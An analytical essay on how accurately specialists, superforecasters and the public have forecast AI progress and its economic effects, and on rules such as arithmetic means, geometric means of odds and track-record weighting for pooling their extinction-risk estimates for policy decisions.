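Mia and Noor disagree only about AI progress, and Omar and Petra disagree only about its effects. In a survey that asked only about expected growth, both pairs would answer 5% and 3%, so their answers wouldn't show what each pair disagreed about.

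The decomposition starts from the law of total variance. With *Y* for growth and *S* for the scenario,

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *S*])

The first term measures how much growth varies within a scenario, averaged over the scenarios. The second measures how much average growth differs between scenarios. Each term then splits into people's own uncertainty and their disagreement with one another. For Mia and Noor, disagreement adds 1 squared percentage point to the variance, all of it from disagreement about which scenario will happen. For Omar and Petra, disagreement adds 2 squared percentage points, all of it from disagreement about effects.

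Karger and colleagues treated the slow and moderate scenarios as one. For the economists, they found these shares of the total variance:

| Source | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Labor force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
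| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread in the economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. The rest is almost entirely disagreement about outcomes within a scenario, and the other groups' results have the same pattern. Disagreement accounts for a larger share on LEAP's questions in general, where *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to their own uncertainty.

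The method is biased toward the conclusion that Karger and colleagues reached. The two people in each invented pair are two points apart in expected growth, yet Omar and Petra's disagreement counts for twice as much as Mia and Noor's. This is because the method measures the four-point gap between Omar and Petra inside the rapid scenario, without halving it to account for the 50% chance that the scenario never happens. But this kind of bias can't plausibly turn a small difference into one of 16.1% against 0.3%.

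Combining the slow and moderate scenarios adds another bias, because economists' disagreement about which of the two will happen then looks like disagreement about their effects. This bias can't matter much for growth in 2030, since the economists' median forecasts for the two scenarios are close, at 2.0% and 2.6%.

The scenarios are a more serious problem. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, and it combines mental work with robotics. One person may imagine AI that barely qualifies while another imagines something far more capable. Their different growth forecasts would then count as disagreement about economics, even though they disagree about AI. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics. Some concern remains, particularly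 for the AI professionals, whose answers ran up to 10%.

Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of "highly capable AI systems". Their more detailed results only partly support this. Of the 16.1% for growth in 2030, 10.5 points come from the slow and moderate scenarios and 5.6 from the rapid one. For the labor force in 2050, the slow and moderate scenarios account for 32.2 of the 39.7 points. Economists forecasting under those scenarios could be disagreeing about immigration, trade or an aging population, which affect growth whatever AI does. The study is strong evidence that disagreement about the pace of AI isn't the main cause of different economic forecasts, but weaker evidence that the main cause is disagreement about AI's effects.

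The LEAP version supports the stronger part of the conclusion. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main study, yet the median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5% in both. This is because, if rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, raising its probability by ten percentage points adds only about 0.1 points to the overall forecast.

The two sides of the small 2023 adversarial collaboration showed a similar pattern for catastrophe. They agreed about when powerful AI would arrive but disagreed about what would follow. LEAP could test this more broadly by applying the same decomposition to its catastrophe questions, which would require each panelist to give the probability of every scenario and the risk of catastrophe in each.

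## Which forecasters have been more accurate about AI

Whether specialists or superforecasters are more accurate can be judged only by comparing their forecasts with what happened. When Grace and colleagues published the first ESPAI results in 2017, they noted that respondents expected many milestones within ten years, so the survey would eventually show how reliable individual experts were. The most useful scores so far come from the XPT and LEAP, in which specialists and superforecasters answered the same questions.

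### The tournament's first scores

In September 2025 the organisers of the XPT scored the 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. The full count is 172, presumably because many of the tournament's 59 questions asked about several dates. The resolved questions covered AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture, and the results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

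Overall, superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and this gap could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

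Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These algorithms were hard to beat because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but not enough to beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

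Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the outcomes that occurred. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
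| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

By Bayes' rule, if one group gave an event 3.5 times the probability that another did, and the event happens, the odds that the first group understands AI progress better are multiplied by 3.5. The four ratios multiply to about 65, so a reader who had trusted the groups equally would now be 98% sure that the specialists understood AI progress better.

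That would be far too confident, because the four results aren't independent. Anyone who failed to foresee how quickly language models would improve after 2022 was likely to get all four wrong. If the four results count as a single surprise, the right ratio is around 3, and the same reader should be about 75% sure.

The climate results are another reason for caution. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. Specialists were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, which is partly why the overall scores were level. AI specialists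 may have known something that generalists didn't, but it's also possible that people tend to expect fast progress in whatever they work on, and that AI happened to be the field where they were right.

Accuracy on the resolved questions also had no clear relationship to forecasts of existential risk. The institute divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their risk estimates for 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This undercuts the finding that people who were good at predicting other forecasters' answers gave much lower estimates of AI risk. If that skill reflected better judgment about the world, the people who predicted real events most accurately should have given lower estimates too.

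### LEAP's forecasts so far

Some of the forecasts LEAP collected in 2025 can now be checked against events. Benjamin Todd (2026) concludes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that AI experts did better but were still too slow, and that leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. The review covers only a selection of questions, and it partly assesses Todd's own work, since Todd has been a LEAP panelist since August 2025, though Todd acknowledges several bad misses.

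The table compares some of the panel's forecasts with the actual results. The results come from Todd, except for the task-length result, which comes from the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, in 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
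| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |

The experts' clearest miss was on FrontierMath. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, only 23% of experts had a median forecast for 2030 that was a score of at least 90%, and AI passed that level more than three years early. However, the panelists were forecasting scores on an older version of the test, where wrong answer keys may have held scores down. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a major update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

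The update can't explain the whole miss. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most panelists, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025, before any corrections. The forecasts may have been low partly because progress seemed to have stalled. OpenAI's o3 had raised the top score from 2% to about 24% around the end of 2024, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives its successor GPT-5, released in August 2025, only about 25%. Todd instead blames having treated a rise from 2% to 4% as more like one from 10% to 12%. When scores improve by a constant factor, it is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

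The task-length question uses a measure from the testing organisation METR. Its researchers collected 170 tasks in software and research, and they express each one's difficulty as the time a human expert needs. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the trend, the length that AI can manage has doubled about every seven months. The top figure was 1.5 hours when LEAP's survey opened on April 20, 2026, a little over eight months before the deadline. Extending the trend gives

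1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours

This is exactly the median expert's answer. Experts and superforecasters had made the most defensible forecast available, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos almost made it obsolete before the survey closed. METR added the model on May 8, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The question hasn't resolved, but another seven-month doubling would put the year-end figure above 6 hours, as Todd had predicted.

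The result for work probably doesn't show that forecasters underestimated how quickly people would adopt AI, even though the final figure of 5.7% was higher than the forecast of 4%. LEAP had told panelists that AI assisted 2% of US work hours in November 2024, so a forecast of 4% meant that use would double in about a year. The researchers who produced the 2% figure later revised it to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If use rose from 4.1% to 5.7%, it grew by about 40%, and the panel had overestimated its growth. The final figure also lies within the revised range for the starting point, so this question provides very little evidence about anyone's judgment.

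### Forecasters who expected fast progress

People who already expected rapid AI progress forecast benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and most were early in their careers. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction.

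| | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
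| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, and forecasts for other benchmarks were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Even these enthusiasts underestimated revenue by nearly half. This was also partly due to an outdated baseline, because the $4.7 billion included a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct baseline, but it grew almost fivefold.

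The survey results don't show that people with short timelines understand AI better. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, though the difference could be chance. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about HLMI, because one thinks the tests measure what matters and the other doesn't. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, two forecasters whose timelines differ largely for this reason.

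### Growth and jobs

AI did better on tests than most people expected, but the economy has changed about as little as they expected. Most forecasters predicted no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there haven't been any. In 2025 *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cited research that found small overall effects on employment and some evidence that employers were hiring fewer young workers for jobs that AI can do.

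The limited economic change so far counts against anyone who assumed that better models would transform the economy immediately. It doesn't help much in choosing between specialists and superforecasters, because both expected little change this soon. It is consistent with the view of the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, who thought powerful AI would arrive this century but take a long time to change the world, but the concerned group also mostly expected the big effects to come later.

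Self-driving cars may be a better test. They accounted for 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, assumes that this share will double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert forecast a similar 20% for 2030 but 7.3% for 2027, more than three times Mayland's number. If regulation and manufacturing slow the spread of self-driving cars as much as Mayland expects, the experts will have been too optimistic.

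### Problems nobody had solved

The largest miss on record is in mathematics. ESPAI respondents estimate when AI will be able to solve long-standing open problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In 2023, the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2050. According to Todd, the median in the December 2024 survey was about 2054.

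In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. It took 17 hours to translate the solution into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and to check it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that the solution covers versions in which an outside force drives the fluid, not the version most people mean, and that OpenAI won't claim the prize. The Clay Institute nevertheless said that the problem "has apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review. The ESPAI question doesn't depend on that review, because it covers long-standing open problems in general, and Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important ones by October. The researchers had expected this to take about 30 years, but it took less than two. Strictly speaking, AI passed the test set by Grace and colleagues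 even earlier, because it concerns only what a leading lab *could* do within a year.

A median of 2054 doesn't rule out 2026. If the chance of success were the same every year and reached 50% after 30 years, the chance of success within two years would be

1 − 0.5^(2/30) ≈ 4.5%

So the forecast gave something like this roughly a 1-in-22 chance. A better reason to distrust the forecast was already visible in 2023. That year's survey put a 50% chance on HLMI by 2047, but on solving a Millennium problem only by 2050. HLMI requires machines to outperform people at *every* task, which surely includes solving hard problems in mathematics, so it shouldn't come first. Different random groups answered the two questions, but the order of the dates still suggests that respondents weren't considering how the milestones relate.

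Other people came much closer, including some who were half joking. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recalls that in 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy said computers should surpass people at proving theorems by 2030, because they had done so at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. Mathematicians took the forecast as a joke because it extrapolated from two data points, but it now looks conservative. Early in 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. That July, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a similar prediction, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

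These successes support the view that insiders know things other people don't, but they're also easy to find in hindsight because people remember bold predictions that came true. According to LEAP's report, leaders of the top AI companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Not all of those predictions can be scored yet.

LEAP asked its own question about the Millennium problems between August 18 and September 15, 2025. Among the 277 experts and 58 superforecasters counted in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 20.4% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help solve one, by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 20.5%. For 2040, the median expert gave 60%, but a quarter of experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

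Mayland gave 40% for 2030, well above both groups, mainly because of what Hassabis had said. Mayland says most of the work was deciding whether to believe the head of an AI company, who had an obvious interest in optimism. That is a different skill from understanding the mathematics. The example suggests that generalists do best when they know which specialists to listen to, though it involves only one forecaster and one question.

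The scoring of this question could penalize forecasters who correctly foresaw a solution, because it counts a problem as solved only once the Clay Institute says so. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. For the one problem that people had solved before, this process took seven years. Mayland therefore gave 2027 only a 2% chance. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, an estimate he now considers "woefully off". If the rules hold, the answer for 2027 will be no and both will get excellent Brier scores, while someone who foresaw the solution but ignored the rules and answered 90% would get a terrible one. Mayland suggests that the rules may also partly explain the low medians for 2030.

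It can also be hard to decide how much of a solution is AI's own work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a dispute about credit for the Navier–Stokes result. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI began its run after hearing that Buckmaster and colleagues had made progress, while OpenAI says it found no influence from Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool. LEAP scores AI assistance by whether five specialists agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI, so a dispute like this could affect the score.

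### Who changed their minds

A forecaster's mistake matters less if they notice it and adjust. In spring 2026, LEAP repeated a question from its first survey about how important AI will be by 2040. People answered on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part both times.

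| | Mean in summer 2025 | Mean in spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters changed their forecasts almost twice as much as experts did, and the gap between the two groups halved. Superforecasters had more to correct because their earlier forecasts were further off, though their supporters can point out that changing one's mind when the facts change is what made them good forecasters.

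Some of the change in answers between the two surveys is noise. 15% of participants raised their answer by more than one point, but 11% lowered theirs by more than one point, and it's hard to think of news from those nine months that should have made AI seem much less important. Sarma and colleagues expect repeated surveys of the same people to help separate real changes of mind from noise, but two rounds are too few to do this for any one person.

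Superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do on some milestones. Their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time is 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. All three dates are later than the trend in task length implies. Going from 1.5-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks takes about 2.4 doublings, or 17 months at the usual rate, which gives a date of September 2027.

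The experts' dates are also hard to reconcile with their own answers about 2026. They expected 3.4 hours by the end of that year, exactly in line with the trend, which would reach eight hours less than nine months later. For eight hours to take until 2030, progress would have to slow sharply just after the end of 2026. Some experts may have good reasons to expect that. More likely, many of them extended the trend when asked for a length and relied on a general feeling about the future when asked for a date, so the form of the question affects even a well-informed panel's answers.

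Superforecasters also gave a slightly earlier median date than experts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), 2047 compared with 2050. LEAP defined AGI as AI that beats a top professional at nearly all desk work at a reasonable cost. Both dates are conditional on a majority of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. Without that condition, the experts' 50% date would be about 2057, estimated from their conditional forecasts of a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065.

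### Fast developments resolve first

All these results are biased, because faster-than-expected progress becomes apparent sooner than slower-than-expected progress. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 milestones a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026, and about ten of them happen. A reviewer who looks only at those ten will conclude that the forecaster badly underestimated AI, because each was given only a 10% chance. The other 90 forecasts count equally toward the forecaster's record, but milestones that AI hasn't reached are rarely written about.

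Several of the most striking misses are forecasts that could be proved too low before their target date, but not too high. The 75% forecast for FrontierMath was for 2030, and critics could score it in 2026 only because AI had already beaten it. If scores had stalled at 40%, the same forecast would still look reasonable today, and nobody could show it was too high until 2030. Similarly, a revenue forecast for December can be proved too low in July, but not too high.

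Questions with a fixed deadline avoid this bias, as long as someone scores all of them at the deadline. AI Digest's survey did this and found a mix of good forecasts, underestimates and overestimates. So the bias probably exaggerates how badly forecasters have done. It doesn't explain all their errors, because forecasts of revenue at the end of 2025 were far too low, and so was Todd's above-average forecast for FrontierMath.

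### From benchmarks to catastrophe

The XPT's superforecasters put only two-fifths as much probability as the specialists on the AI advances that happened. There is no good reason to think their estimates of AI risk are too low by the same factor. Someone can underestimate test scores and still be right about how governments would respond to a dangerous system, or how hard it would be to kill everyone. Even correcting by that factor would raise the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by AI to only about 1%, a third of the specialists' 3%.

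The closest thing to a scored forecast of danger is in AI Digest's survey, where AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models during 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These median forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.26, no better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, although the same respondents had been close on most benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that they particularly underestimated how much AI could help non-experts with biology. Three ratings are limited evidence, and they reflect OpenAI's judgment of what its models could do rather than actual harm.

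More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on existential risk. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the odds in favour of the specialists will increase ninefold, but if he doesn't, the odds in favour of the superforecasters will increase by only about 9% (0.99/0.91 ≈ 1.09), because both groups expected that outcome.

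The extinction forecasts will provide even less evidence about which group is more accurate. The two groups put the probability of extinction by 2030 at 0.02% and 0.0001%, so humanity's survival until then should raise the odds in favour of the superforecasters by a factor of about 1.0002.

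## How to combine these forecasts for policy

The specialists put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Nothing due in the next few years will show which estimate is better. A government that wants to use these forecasts now can follow one group, report both forecasts, or pool them into one probability. The common pooling rules can give very different results.

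### Averaging probabilities or odds

The simplest rules are the median and the arithmetic mean, which is the ordinary average. Many people who study forecasting prefer the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. To pool *n* forecasts, multiply their odds together and take the *n*th root:

pooled odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

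Dividing the pooled odds by one plus the pooled odds turns them back into a probability.

The specialists' 3% is equivalent to odds of about 0.0309, and the superforecasters' 0.38% to odds of about 0.0038. The geometric mean of these odds is about 0.0109, which is a probability of 1.07%. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 1.69%, and so is the median, because there are only two numbers. All three methods give the two groups equal weight here, although the tournament had three times as many superforecasters as AI specialists.

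| Forecasts to combine | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% and 0.38% | 1.69% | 1.07% | 1.6 |
| 5% and 1 in 15 million | 2.5% | 0.006% | about 420 |

The second pair is the public's median forecast of human extinction from any cause, first as a percentage and then as odds after respondents saw examples of rare events. The arithmetic mean of the two implies 200 million expected deaths, and the geometric mean of odds implies fewer than 500,000. The arithmetic mean of two forecasts is always at least half the higher one, so it would stay at about 2.5% whether the lower forecast were 1 in 15 thousand or 1 in 15 billion. The geometric mean of odds would rise about 30-fold in the first case and fall about 30-fold in the second.

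The arithmetic mean is the right rule when one forecast is correct and there is no way to tell which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers somebody who knows nothing about a subject and hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the probability is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%, whereas the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If one engineer thinks a bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another thinks the chance is one in a billion, the geometric mean of odds is about 0.003%, which sounds safe enough to drive across, but the arithmetic mean is 25%.

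The geometric mean of odds makes more sense when every forecaster has already considered what the others know and means their small numbers literally. The difference between 1% and 0.1% is then informative, and the arithmetic mean barely reflects it. In an example from Adamczewski, replacing the forecasts 1% and 10% with 0.1% and 10% lowers the arithmetic mean only from 5.5% to 5.05%, but lowers the geometric mean of odds from 3.2% to 1.0%.

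If every forecaster learns something that triples their odds, the geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether the analyst pools the forecasts before or after the update. With the arithmetic mean of probabilities, the order matters, though only slightly for forecasts of 3% and 0.38%, which give 4.9% if pooled first and 4.8% if updated first. The geometric mean of odds has also tended to beat the other two rules on large collections of resolved questions. Few of those questions were about one-in-a-million events, so this record doesn't settle which rule to use for extinction.

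A single forecast of exactly 0% makes the geometric mean of odds zero, regardless of the other forecasts. Six of the 88 superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave that answer for extinction by AI. An analyst can replace the zeros with a small number, but the choice of number affects the result. Using one in a quadrillion instead of one in a million would reduce the superforecasters' pooled odds to about a quarter of their value.

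The median avoids this problem, because an answer of zero counts the same as any other answer below the middle. It is a good choice when some people have misread the question or typed a careless number. It also describes a typical member of the group, which neither mean does reliably.

### What a median hides

A group's median forecast may not be close to what most of its members believe. In the tournament, half of the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.38% or less, but some forecasts within that half differed by many orders of magnitude. The highest superforecaster forecast was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. All but two of the 29 AI specialists gave forecasts spread fairly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. Their median of 3% is therefore the middle of a very wide range, and most of their forecasts were not close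 to it.

Two groups' forecasts can also have the same median but imply very different expected harm. Suppose three forecasters answer 0.1%, 0.38% and 0.5%, and three others answer one in a billion, 0.38% and 40%. Both medians are 0.38%, but the arithmetic means are about 0.33% and 13.5%. In the second group, nearly all the expected harm comes from one person's forecast. Anyone using the group's forecast should know this, whether they think that person is unreliable or the only one who understands the problem.

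### How the analysis moves ESPAI's dates

The rules for pooling forecasts also affect the predicted dates. Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 ESPAI answers, changing the organisers' methods for fitting a curve to each person's answers, pooling the curves, and treating the questions about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL).

The organisers' gamma curves have only two adjustable numbers, so they usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which makes the odds 777 times too high. More than 15% of the fits appear extremely poor. Adamczewski replaced them with more flexible curves that match all three points, but this made hardly any difference to the combined forecast. The mathematics behind the flexible curves is proprietary, though the fitted curves and the analysis code are public.

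Pooling by the median instead of the mean changed the forecast much more, mainly at low and high probabilities. The median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it, so it gives later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones. Merging HLMI with FAOL mattered most for the 50% date.

| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
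| FAOL only, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The published 50% date for FAOL is 2116. Adamczewski's table has 2110.)

When Adamczewski kept HLMI and FAOL separate but used the new curves and the median, the 50% dates stayed very close to the published ones. The move in the 50% date from 2047 to 2073 therefore comes almost entirely from merging the two questions. The effect of the median shows in the merged 80% date, which came out seven years earlier than for HLMI alone, even though adding the much later FAOL forecasts should have delayed it.

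The merged forecast also looks more certain than it should. Its probability rises from 20% to 80% over 55 years, compared with 79 years for HLMI and almost 800 for FAOL under the old method, even though the respondents hadn't become any more confident. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that using the median is an improvement, and chose it partly because the median gives the same curve whether one pools the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability.

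Adamczewski is much more confident about showing how far respondents disagree. The middle half of the individual forecasts runs from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% for automation by 2103. The survey's earlier charts showed a far narrower range, the 95% confidence interval around the mean. That interval measures the precision of the average, but a casual reader could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion.

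### Weighting forecasters by their record

An analyst can also give more weight to people who have been right before. In the best-known method, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts answer test questions from their own field, to which the organisers know the answers or soon will. For each quantity, an expert gives three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. About 90% of a well-calibrated expert's ranges, from lowest value to highest, should therefore contain the truth.

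Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly as the expert being scored, by chance alone. The expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how informative their answers are, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts with very poor calibration can get zero weight.

Suppose Quinn and Rosa each give ranges for ten test questions. The true answer falls outside Quinn's range twice, once above and once below, and outside Rosa's four times, twice above and twice below. The other true answers are split evenly above and below their middle estimates. Their calibration scores are about 0.83 and 0.10, so if their ranges are equally informative, Quinn gets about eight times Rosa's weight. If Quinn then gives a disaster a 1% chance and Rosa gives it 10%, the weighted mean is about 2%, compared with 5.5% with equal weights.

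Choosing forecasters by their record can help a lot when there are many past results to judge them by. Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI forecasting programs, or bots, compete with each other and with professional human forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, where 0 means equally good, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Adding weak forecasters to a pool can make its forecasts worse.

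There is almost no evidence for choosing between forecasters on AI catastrophe. Test questions are useful only if they require the same judgment as the real question, and no question about an AI catastrophe on this scale has resolved. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers relative to superforecasters. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had failed.

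In the tournament's short-run results, specialists did better on AI progress and worse on climate technology, which would support weighting their forecasts differently by subject. The mean forecast of extinction by AI is 2.3% if specialists get three-quarters of the weight and 1.0% if they get one-quarter. Weighting individuals by their overall accuracy would probably change the pooled risk very little, because accuracy barely correlated with forecasts of existential risk.

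Weighting forecasters by their past accuracy is reasonable for questions about next year's AI capabilities, because the new questions resemble those already scored. For forecasts of extinction risk, equal weights for the two groups are no better supported by evidence than weights of three to one, but they are easier to explain and harder to manipulate.

### One number or several

Adamczewski argues for a single headline result because readers will remember only one. If the organisers publish separate dates for HLMI and FAOL, people can pick whichever suits them, and most articles that cite the survey use the HLMI date. A merged estimate would at least take the later FAOL answers into account. Adamczewski also points out that the organisers already pool the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so anyone who objects on principle to combining different wordings should object to that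 too.

These are good arguments against reporting two dates without combining them. Fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions are about the same event, so an average of their answers is still an estimate for that event. But HLMI and FAOL may be different events, in which case 2073 is not a forecast of either. Adamczewski's equal weighting of the two questions is also arbitrary. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question, so counting every answer equally would have produced an earlier date.

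Pooling specialists with superforecasters has a similar drawback. The average of 1.69% doesn't show that one group's median is eight times the other's, which anyone deciding how much to spend on research into the disagreement needs to know. A single average also can't show whether experts disagree over facts, theoretical models or values. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers need clarity about this more than they need a consensus.

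It is better to publish the separate results first and then a pooled number for people who need one. The pooled number can be the headline if the question wordings describe the same event. Otherwise, the headline should be the result from the question that matches the decision.

### Matching the summary to the decision

A government comparing the costs and benefits of a safety programme needs the expected loss, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do. The arithmetic mean of the forecast probabilities is usually the best summary for this purpose, because it gives weight to the possibility that the most worried forecasters are right.

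Suppose a programme costs $1 trillion and would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth, and the government is willing to pay $1 million to save a life. The programme is worth it if it saves at least a million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. It saves 13.5 million at a risk of 1.69% and 8.6 million at 1.07%, so the choice of pooling rule doesn't affect the decision. The choice does matter when pooling the public's two answers, because the programme saves 20 million lives at 2.5% but fewer than 50,000 at 0.006%. When the decision depends on the pooling rule, the government should pay for better elicitation before relying on the pooled forecast.

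Early preparation depends on when a forecast reaches a low probability, such as 20%, rather than on the 50% date that most people quote. For example, an agency might need ten years to train inspectors and build laboratories, and want to be ready by the time full automation has a 20% chance of being feasible. The HLMI curve puts that date at 2031, so the agency would already be late in 2026. Adamczewski's merged curve puts it at 2048, so the agency could wait until 2038.

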